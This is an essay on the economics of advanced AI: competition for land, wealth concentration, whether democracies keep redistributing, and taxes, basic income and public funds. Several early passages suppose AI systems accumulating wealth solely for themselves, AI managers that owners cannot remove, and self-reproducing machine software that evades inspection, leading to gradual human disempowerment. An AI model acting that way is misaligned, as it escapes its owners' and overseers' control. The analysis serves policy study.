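In a 2018 presentation, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek treats people and machines as the same kind of economic entity. Both supply labour, and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Together they use up everything the economy produces:

X_h + X_m = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X is what each group uses, L is its labour and A is its productivity, with h for humans and m for machines. T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. When machines are unproductive, supporting more of them leaves less for people. More productive machines can increase what people have, but the two groups can still compete for T because it is scarce.

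Suppose a day's human work frees compute worth $8, and machines would pay $10 for the land and energy that produce a day's food. People who own nothing then cannot afford to eat, even though nobody has broken a contract or stolen anything. The Darden School of Business reports that Korinek worries such competition for resources could push most people below subsistence. His suggested remedies include guaranteeing a subsistence income, steering technical progress, and reserving some property for humans.

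Machines owned by people could also bid up the price of land, but those people would own the profits and could spend them on food or pay tax on them. If an AI system owned the profits and its only goal was to accumulate wealth, no person would have a claim on them, and the system would buy from people only what helped it accumulate more.

Such a system could outgrow other owners even faster than the frugal families in the earlier example. At the same 20% return, if it reinvested everything while people spent half their returns, its share of all wealth could grow from 1% to more than half in 53 years instead of 66. It would have no living expenses beyond maintenance and no heirs to squander its wealth. Taxes could slow it down if the government could still enforce them.

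Banning AI systems from owning property would keep the legal claim with people, but it would not ensure that they used it. An AI manager could reinvest every dollar while the human owner approved whatever it proposed. Owners would therefore also need the practical power to withdraw money and replace the manager. If the welfare of AI systems counts, as Perrier's theorem allows, lawmakers would also have to weigh any harm the ban might do to those systems.

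### Drift without AI ownership

Production can stop serving people even if people own every firm. This happens in the model of mutant machines mentioned earlier, from Ely and Szentes (2024), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines, which run copies of the same software. The efficient machine replaces itself once and then makes consumer goods, but small copying errors create mutants that make slightly more machines.

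If buyers can identify each machine's software exactly, the efficient outcome can be stable, because the price of mutant machines can fall to zero. Firms then give mutants less electricity, and they do not spread. If buyers see only a noisy signal of how many machines each machine makes, the efficient outcome is unstable and mutants take over.

Small deviations are hard to detect. Suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, though errors near that limit are rare, and buyers destroy every machine they can identify as a mutant's offspring. A mutant that makes 1.01 machines instead of 1 might escape detection 99.5% of the time. It would then leave an average of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, surviving copies, so the number of mutants would grow by about 0.5% per generation.

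The result depends on both the size and the distribution of errors. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same mutant would escape only 95% of the time and leave about 0.96 copies, so it would die out. Their claim that even the slightest lack of transparency leads to catastrophe is therefore too strong for this kind of noise.

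Real developers can also retrain an AI system or go back to an earlier version, but nobody in the model can correct the software. That protection would weaken if AI systems trained their successors and people checked only the results. Inspectors would then need to look for small, persistent shifts towards self-reproduction across many generations, because tests of individual machines could miss them.

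## Whether democracies would keep redistributing once labour loses its economic weight

If most income comes from machines that few people own, most households will depend on government payments funded by taxes. Voters can insist on such payments today, but some researchers doubt they still could once nobody needed their work.

### The argument from lost leverage

The argument has three premises:

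1. States serve their people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI systems could take over all of these roles.
3. Rulers who do not depend on people have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to make them.

If all three hold, automation weakens people's protection even if no law changes.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think voting protects people less than the state's need for their cooperation does. For example, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and tax collection relies mostly on people paying voluntarily. This protection could disappear without anyone planning a takeover. In their scenario, governments adopt AI because it is cheaper and rival states are adopting it. Public services may improve and elections continue, while officials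 increasingly rely on AI systems to draft and interpret the law. Companies use their growing wealth to win policies that make them richer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while AI erodes the economic and political systems around it.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the incentive to invest in people. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $15,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $100,000 in today's money. A government that taxes earnings at 30% gets back twice what it spent, but it gets back nothing if the pupil never earns a wage.

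Trammell and Patel attribute a historical version of this argument to Ben Garfinkel. Industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and democracy followed. If automation takes that power away, democracy may be lost too.

### Why elites extended the vote

The best-known formal account of how people won the vote only partly supports this argument. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a rich elite handed power to people who would tax it because the elite feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise to share its wealth.

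A simple example based on their model shows why. A poor household earns 10 a year. It would have 16 if the rich paid the taxes that a poor majority would choose, and 13 after a revolution, which destroys some of the wealth it seizes. Revolution is possible only in years when the poor happen to be organised. The rich can offer 16 in such a year, but they will stop paying once the threat of revolution passes. If the household values next year's income at 90% of this year's, the offer beats revolution only if the threat returns in at least 44% of years. When unrest is rarer than that, the rich have to extend the vote to the poor, because voters can keep the transfers going in quiet years.

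Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

In this model, the poor have power because they can revolt, not because they can withhold their work. Automation would therefore weaken them mainly by making revolt hopeless. If automated policing cut what the household could expect from a revolution from 13 to less than 10, the rich would concede nothing. But if revolt stayed possible, automation could make it more tempting, because wealth would be more unequal and machines are easier to seize than skills.

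The model also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have formed parties. The model therefore explains how democracy began, but does not show that it would end if the original threat faded.

Historians and economists also disagree about why countries extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class all contributed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of this literature, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force and gives more weight to mass armies, the taxes that paid for wars, and industry's need for educated workers. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Automation could remove all of these reasons for extending the vote. However,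 Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither narrowed the franchise afterwards, so democracies can evidently survive the loss of at least one of the conditions that helped to produce them.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments, such as those of oil-rich states, already live largely on income their citizens do not produce. If governments respond to their people because they depend on what those people produce, these states should be less responsive. The evidence supports this for autocracies, though researchers dispute how widely it applies.

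Ross (2015) concludes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that oil makes autocracies last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy between 1960 and the time of the review. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, warn that lasting differences between countries could produce such a pattern even if oil had no effect. They followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross reply in *The Big Oil Change* that this may be true for the years before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced curse since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments capturing oil income that had gone to foreign companies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the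 Resource Curse*, find that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies elsewhere.

Ross describes the results for existing democracies as mixed. Some studies find that oil stabilises democracies, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps wealthy democracies with strong institutions but undermines weaker ones. Norway, which was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, fits the favourable case. According to Drago and Laine, it gets about 30% of its public revenue from oil, close to the third that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets from mining. Yet Norway's public fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

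Autocracies with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would survive AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

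Oil states differ from automated economies in two important ways. Their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, so their record doesn't show what happens when machines do that work too. Their governments also usually control the oil, whereas most AI income first goes to private companies. In a rich democracy, wealthy owners' influence over the government may therefore be a more immediate danger than the government no longer needing its citizens' money.

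### Pensioners

Pensioners are the largest group in today's democracies who have political power without working. They cannot strike, and most are too old for military service, but they vote at high rates. Britain raises its state pension each year by wage growth, inflation or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Between 2016 and 2020, it froze most working-age benefits while pensions kept rising, even though younger claimants were closer to the labour market and many had jobs.

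Pensions are good evidence that a group can keep its transfers without being needed for production, but weaker evidence that everybody could. Most voters see pensions as earned through work, and most workers who pay for them expect to draw one. The owners of machines would have no such reason to support people without capital, since few owners would expect to become poor. Pensioners also live in states that still depend on other people's work.

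### Votes and other sources of power

Automation would increase what most voters stand to gain from redistribution. Suppose 100 people earn equal wages and ten of them own all the capital. The government introduces a 10% tax on all income and shares the proceeds equally. If the tax does not change what the economy produces, its effects are:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
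| Average income | 100 | 200 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
| Gain for each person without capital | 4 | 18 |
| Loss for each owner | 36 | 162 |

After automation, the 90 people without capital would gain 4.5 times as much from the tax as before, and the owners would lose 4.5 times as much. A fall in labour's share therefore gives people without capital more reason to demand redistribution and owners more reason to block it.

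Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because high incomes would no longer encourage work and voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than wages. They see owners' ability to move their investments abroad as the main practical obstacle. However, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality after tax.

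Another reply, made in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that the remedies for disempowerment are political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But the dispute is over whether officials would continue to honour that power. Constitutions and courts make it harder for officials to disregard it, but not impossible. Von Knebel cites a study that found 36 democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s, and that only a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid breaking down. These democracies collapsed while their economies still relied on human labour, so workers' economic leverage has not been a dependable safeguard either.

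Trammell and Patel also argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. If many people could do serious damage, for example with engineered viruses, the rich would have a reason to share even with people whose work was worthless. They hope societies can find a way to give everyone enough power to have a say without giving anyone enough to destroy the world.

This is a valid objection to the claim that only workers can have power, but it describes a dangerous way to protect a democracy. A small group willing to cause mass deaths would gain as much influence as a peaceful majority. Governments would also have good reason to prevent such threats, and Boix expects AI to strengthen their ability to monitor and repress people. He also warns that emerging economies may lose industry to richer countries, and with it some of the economic conditions that support democracy.

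### What wealth can buy

Krugman argues that a falling labour share speeds up the slide into oligarchy, because much of the income from capital goes to a small, very wealthy class. Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 policy questions, is the best-known evidence on how often the rich already get the policies they want. They estimate that the US government adopts about 45% of changes that four-fifths of affluent Americans support, but only 18% of changes that one-fifth of them support. When they control for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of average citizens make almost no difference.

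That result may exaggerate how often ordinary people lose. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) found that the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the same questions. When they disagreed, the affluent won 53% of the time. Neither study measures political spending directly.

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on American elections in 2025, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. According to NOTUS (2026), the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related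 nonprofit, according to WYSU (2026), though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections.

The money achieved little in the congressional elections of November 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. The most they spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In an earlier New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost despite about $15 million in support from Public First, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

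High success rates can hide such failures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups also favoured safe seats. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

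These results show that voters can defeat well-funded candidates when they care about an issue. They are weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because the contests were about AI regulation and data centres, not about taxing capital, and AI money was on both sides. The industry could also spend far more, since the entire $79 million equals about 0.007% of Anthropic's value just after its stock-market listing. It may also gain influence without spending. White attributes much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them.

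### Telling the two views apart

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue, and expect the intelligence curse to be taking hold when the mix looks more like an oil state's. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. The revenue mix is a poor test on its own, and how governments spend the money is more informative. If most income goes to capital, even a generous government will have to tax capital heavily, and Norway already looks like an oil state by this measure.

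| As labour's share falls | If economic leverage matters most | If votes are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to people without capital | Stay flat or shrink relative to national income | Grow to replace much of the lost wages |
| Public spending on health and education | Falls where it no longer raises output | Continues because voters value it |
| Policy when the rich and the middle class disagree | The rich win increasingly often | The balance stays near today's or moves towards the middle class |
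| Limits on voting and protest | Become tighter, especially once policing is automated | Show no link with automation |

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9% of GDP. If a democracy went through such a change and transferred only 1% of GDP, that would be strong evidence for the leverage argument, particularly if polls showed that most voters wanted larger transfers.

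American transfers have grown since labour's share began to fall, from about an eighth of personal income in 2000 to more than a sixth in recent years. Much of that growth comes from ageing and health costs, so it mainly repeats the evidence from pensioners. It would be more useful to compare democracies whose populations aged at similar rates but whose labour shares fell at different speeds. Even then, a country that kept up its transfers while it still needed human police and soldiers would not have faced the situation that most worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which the state no longer needs them.

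## Taxes, public ownership and guaranteed incomes

A government that wanted to keep redistributing would have to decide how much to pay people, what to tax, and whether to own some of the capital itself.

### What a guaranteed income would cost

A guaranteed income takes up a share of output equal to the payment per person divided by output per person. The 2026 federal poverty guideline for an American living alone is $15,960 a year, according to the US health department's *2026 Poverty Guidelines Computations* (2026). The United States produces about $32 trillion a year, or roughly $93,600 for each of its 342 million people. Paying everyone $15,960 a year would cost about $5.5 trillion, or 17% of output.

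| Payment per person | Share of today's output | If output doubles | If output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,960 | 17% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| $30,000 | 32% | 16% | 3.2% |
| $60,000 | 64% | 32% | 6.4% |

Growth makes the payment cheap relative to output only if the payment stays fixed. If it rose in line with average output, it would cost 17% of output however rich the country became.

American governments already collect about 25% of output in tax. Another 17 percentage points would bring the total close to the level in France or Denmark. The net transfer would be much smaller than $5.5 trillion, because most people who received the payment would also pay some of the tax. Under a flat tax on all income, someone with an average income would break even.

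Abolishing existing benefits would be a poor way to pay for a guaranteed income. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate that giving each person $15,000 would cost nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. But $15,000 is less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit, so many pensioners would be much worse off.

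### What governments could tax

| Tax base | What it can raise | What it discourages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Less as labour's share falls | Work | Income from capital |
| Consumption | A great deal, while people spend most of their income | Work, and buying services instead of doing things at home | Income that owners reinvest |
| Capital income | More as capital's share rises | Saving and investment | Gains that owners have not realised, profits moved abroad |
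| Wealth | More as fortunes grow | Saving and investment | Assets that are hard to value or easy to move |
| Inheritances | Little in most years | Saving for heirs | Fortunes in trusts, owners who live very long |
| Land and natural resources | At most about 5% of output | Almost nothing | Machines |
| Compute and robots | More as machines multiply | Building machines | Other capital, machines abroad |

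Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a ceiling on what a wage tax can raise. If labour's share of output is s and working hours respond to after-tax pay with an elasticity of ε, the most it can raise, as a share of output, is:

s / (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%. American governments now collect more than 18% of output.

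A consumption tax reaches people who live on capital when they spend. Raising all current US revenue this way would require a tax of about 37.5% on consumption, compared with 31% on personal income under a flat income tax. The main limits are evasion and the advantage the tax gives to untaxed work at home, such as cooking instead of eating out.

The effect of a tax on capital income depends on whether the income is a normal return or a rent. A normal return is the minimum investors need to make an investment, and anything above that is rent. Taxing rents does not discourage investment. An AI company with a near-monopoly might earn large rents, but they are hard to measure because a successful company's high profit may partly compensate investors for the risk that it would fail.

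Land earns the purest form of rent because landlords cannot make less of it when it is taxed. But natural resources earn only about 5% of income, and nobody would be willing to own them if a tax took more than that. Trammell and Patel conclude that resource taxes cannot limit inequality. These taxes could still fund a basic income. If resources kept their 5% share, taxing all of it would cover the poverty-line payment once output per person had grown about 3.4-fold.

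Trammell and Patel also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and about half of what they leave is left unintentionally, because they died before spending it. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax people pay while alive.

### Chips, robots and tokens

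Proposals for "AI taxes" include taxes on capital and taxes on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood classify taxes on chips and robots as capital taxes, which make production less efficient. If a tax makes chips cost more, for example, a drug company may do less computing than would be worthwhile. A tax on AI services that households buy for themselves is a consumption tax and doesn't change how goods are produced. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore collect token taxes like a value-added tax and exempt business use. This advice suits companies that own a lot of chips. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, although Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

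Taxing machines that replace workers can encourage engineers to build tools that help workers instead, but such a tax stops being useful once labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that the best policy includes a tax on AI once people in cognitive occupations begin to find manual work attractive.

A token tax may also lose its base. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models an economy in which software becomes abundant and physical capital, such as chips and robots, becomes the bottleneck. AI software's share of income then falls towards zero, while physical capital's share approaches 100%. A token tax could raise money for some years, but a permanent system would have to tax the hardware. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI is harder to tax than a factory robot because it is intangible,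 mobile and embedded in many services.

### Why a consumption tax is efficient but leaves ownership concentrated

Suppose machines are the only input to production and return 20% a year. An owner can spend $100 now or invest it and spend $120 next year. If the government takes half of everything people spend, the owner can buy $50 of goods now or $60 next year. Waiting still earns 20%, so the tax does not discourage saving. Under a 50% tax on capital income, the owner could instead spend $100 now or $110 next year, which halves the reward for waiting.

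The government can therefore redistribute without slowing growth if it divides the revenue from the consumption tax equally. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in this simple economy, a high enough tax rate brings everyone's consumption as close to equal as the government wants.

Ownership still becomes concentrated under a flat consumption tax. In the earlier example, a family that saved 90% of its income grew its fortune by 18% a year, and one that saved half grew it by 10%. The tax changes neither rate, and a household that spends its whole payment still owns nothing. The tax also takes a smaller share of owners' income as ownership shifts to the biggest savers. If it takes half of all spending, a family that saves half its income pays 25% of its income in tax, and one that saves 90% pays 5%.

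Trammell and Patel accept that the tax is efficient, but they want to spread ownership as well as income because ownership brings power. Spreading ownership requires the tax bill to rise as a proportion of wealth.

A consumption tax fails completely if the income never reaches a human consumer. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and use it for their own purposes. The government then has to tax the capital directly, which is like deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. In their simplest version, the best annual tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital. Capital that would have grown by 20% a year still grows by 15%. If people care more about steady consumption, the best rate rises to about 11%, and growth falls to about 7%.

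### Whether taxing capital lowers wages

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. They concede that it would do more harm than a capital tax does today, because it would permanently reduce growth, but they think keeping ownership widely spread is worth that harm.

Albrecht replies in Economic Forces that the tax would hurt workers for as long as labour matters. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax, and the government takes a quarter of all returns. Savers then invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn 6.7% before tax. Each worker has fewer machines, so wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still consume it instead of investing.

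The table gives a simple test of both arguments. Output starts at 100, the government taxes capital income at 25%, and workers receive all the revenue. The first two rows assume that capital earns a third of income and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.

| Case | Workers' income before the tax | Wages after | Revenue | Workers' income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
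| The amount of capital cannot change | 66.7 | 66.7 | 8.3 | 75.0 |
| Savers insist on the old after-tax return | 66.7 | 57.7 | 7.2 | 65.0 |
| Machines are perfect substitutes for workers (first year) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 32.5 |

The first row shows the economy just after a surprise tax, when workers gain. If savers behave as Albrecht assumes, the economy moves to the state shown in the second row as machines wear out, and workers end up worse off even though they receive all the tax revenue.

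The third row supports Trammell and Patel. Wages no longer depend on the number of machines, and technology fixes what each machine earns before tax, so owners cannot pass the tax on. The tax does slow growth. If machines return 20% and owners save 90% of their after-tax income, capital grows by 13.5% a year instead of 18%, and after 30 years it is less than a third of what it would have been without the tax. People without capital still gain, since they would have had no claim on the extra machines. But if the tax pushed the return below what savers require, owners would let the machines wear out and the revenue would disappear.

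Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital hurts workers more when machines can easily replace them, but this is only indirectly true. If savers' behaviour fixes the after-tax return, the percentage fall in wages from a small tax depends on the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share. Easier substitution makes the capital stock shrink more, but it makes wages fall further only if it raises that ratio.

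Albrecht's argument is therefore stronger for the transition, while Trammell and Patel's is stronger for an economy close to full automation. How much harm a capital tax would do during the transition depends on how strongly saving responds to it. Albrecht treats a fixed required return as a useful benchmark but accepts that it could be wrong. Taxes on consumption, land and identifiable rents avoid much of the harm of a capital tax, so they are safer while most people still live on wages.

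Taxing AI companies' profits may not raise enough at first to compensate the workers AI replaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises those of the engineers who build it. Even if one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the replaced workers' losses, so the government also has to tax the engineers. Later, taxing the profits alone is enough. If AI producers compete, the tax rate needed to maintain replaced workers' old standard of living rises and then falls as AI improves. The rate needed to give them an equal share of the gains keeps rising.

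Jackson and Kanik note that some AI developers have called for such taxes. OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments rely more on taxing capital gains and corporate income. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the answer will involve "taxes on people like me".

### Why capital would become more mobile

Investors can already move capital more easily than workers can move house. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to widen the difference, mainly because investors can move capital by building the next machine somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor maintains the machines in the high-tax country but invests all profits in the other. At a return of 5%, it takes about eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At 20%, it takes just over two. If machines also lose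 30% of their value each year and the investor stops replacing them in the high-tax country, it takes about nine months.

Today, a factory has to be near people who can run it. Robot factories could operate in places with few inhabitants, and eventually perhaps in international waters or space, where no country collects tax.

International tax agreements would become more useful but harder to enforce. Tax havens now have small economies because they have small populations, so large countries can punish them easily. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

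Some taxes are harder to avoid by moving abroad. A consumption tax applies where people live, and a land tax applies to something that cannot be moved. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a proposal by Mark Garman to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales. To avoid paying, a company would have to give up its customers in that country.

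### Four scenarios for the US budget

Faster growth would not automatically give the government enough money to compensate people who lose out. Dynan and colleagues estimated in July 2026 how four AI scenarios would affect federal debt if tax and spending rules stayed the same. Without the additional growth, debt would rise over 30 years from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%.

| Scenario | GDP after 30 years, compared with the baseline | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
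|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | +16% | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal growth | +16% | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Unequal growth with job losses | +16% | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Capital takes all the gains, with larger job losses | +35% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

The last scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth as the others but reduces debt no more than the two before it, because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the federal tax rate on the additional capital income at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% on all income of the richest fifth. If the extra income went to the richest fifth as both capital and labour income and were taxed at the higher rate, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

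Much of the improvement may also be illusory. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise only with prices. Congress has usually kept revenue and most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so it might well spend the savings.

These scenarios are mild compared with others in the literature on full automation. GDP rises by 35% over three decades in the most extreme one, whereas in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario it is 32% higher by 2030. They show that today's tax rules would work badly under a moderate shift towards capital.

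### What cash payments do

The usual worry about a basic income is that people will work less. Dynan and colleagues describe the effects of unconditional payments on work as modest to moderate. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce total employment, though it increased part-time work. In a trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied, 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group.

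We can learn little from either case about a payment large enough to live on. Alaska's dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and people in a three-year trial know they will need a job afterwards. If there were permanently too few jobs, however, having fewer people look for work would do little harm.

Many people want work for more than the money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, two-thirds thought a future in which robots do almost all jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in that future, 39% chose a public job for anyone who wants one and 31% chose a universal payment. Dynan and colleagues suggest that public jobs could include caring for children and older people, which needs little equipment and which people would still value.

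A cash payment also needs a rule for how it grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends linking the payment to capital income, and warns that owners would lobby for slower increases. A payment that grew by 2% a year while output grew by 10% would lose more than half its value relative to output in 11 years.

### Owning the capital instead

If the public owns a quarter of all companies, it receives a quarter of their profits, much as it would from a 25% tax. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages in ownership. Companies try hard to reduce their taxable profits but want to reward their shareholders. Governments may find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate, and people may see dividends as income they are entitled to. The payments also grow with profits, without a separate rule.

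Norway has the best-known public fund. It invests oil revenue in companies around the world, mostly as a passive shareholder, and the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year. The fund holds more than $300,000 per Norwegian, so 3% is over $9,000 per person. Norway spends this money through its ordinary budget instead of paying dividends to citizens.

Alaska pays its residents dividends from a state-owned fund, but its experience weakens the claim that public ownership is politically safer. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016 to save money. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that payments depend on annual decisions by the legislature, so residents had no secure right to the income even though the state kept its fund.

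A fund meant to replace wages would need $182 trillion to give every American a poverty-line income at a 3% annual payout. That is more than four times the value of all the shares American households own. If machines returned 20% a year and the fund could pay out 15% while still growing, $36 trillion would be enough. A stake in a single company would add little. A tenth of Anthropic, just after its listing, was worth about $320 per American, which would provide about $10 a year at a 3% payout.

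How a government acquires the shares matters as much as how many it holds. Buying $100 of shares for $100 redistributes nothing by itself. If the government borrows the money, taxpayers are betting that the shares will return more than the interest. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose instead that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. A company with 90 shares could issue ten new ones to the public fund, which would then own a tenth of the company without the company paying any cash. The difficulties are deciding which companies count as AI companies and convincing investors that the tax will not be repeated. If investors expect it every few years, it will discourage investment like any other capital tax.

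Governments could also give shares directly to individuals, a policy known as universal basic capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that people must not be able to sell these shares or accumulate more of them, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again. A US programme that started taking contributions in July 2026 illustrates the problem. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a 5% return, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the time the child is 18, while a child whose family contributes the maximum every year has more than $140,000.

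AI companies can also promise to share any exceptional profits they make, an arrangement called a windfall clause. Korinek and Lockwood include such clauses among the measures to prepare before labour loses its value. A company pays nothing if the windfall never comes, so agreeing early is easy. But the clauses are voluntary, and a company that reinvests everything may never report the profits that would trigger a payment. They could supplement a tax or a public fund but are too weak to replace either.

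Starting early matters more for public ownership than for cash payments, because a fund that buys shares after prices have risen gets less of the gain. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a government could begin with modest purchases, or pass a law now that starts them automatically once capital's share of income exceeds a set level. An automatic rule would avoid a large bet on AI, but share prices would probably rise before capital's measured share of income did. Small purchases now would give better protection, though the fund would lose some money if the AI boom failed.
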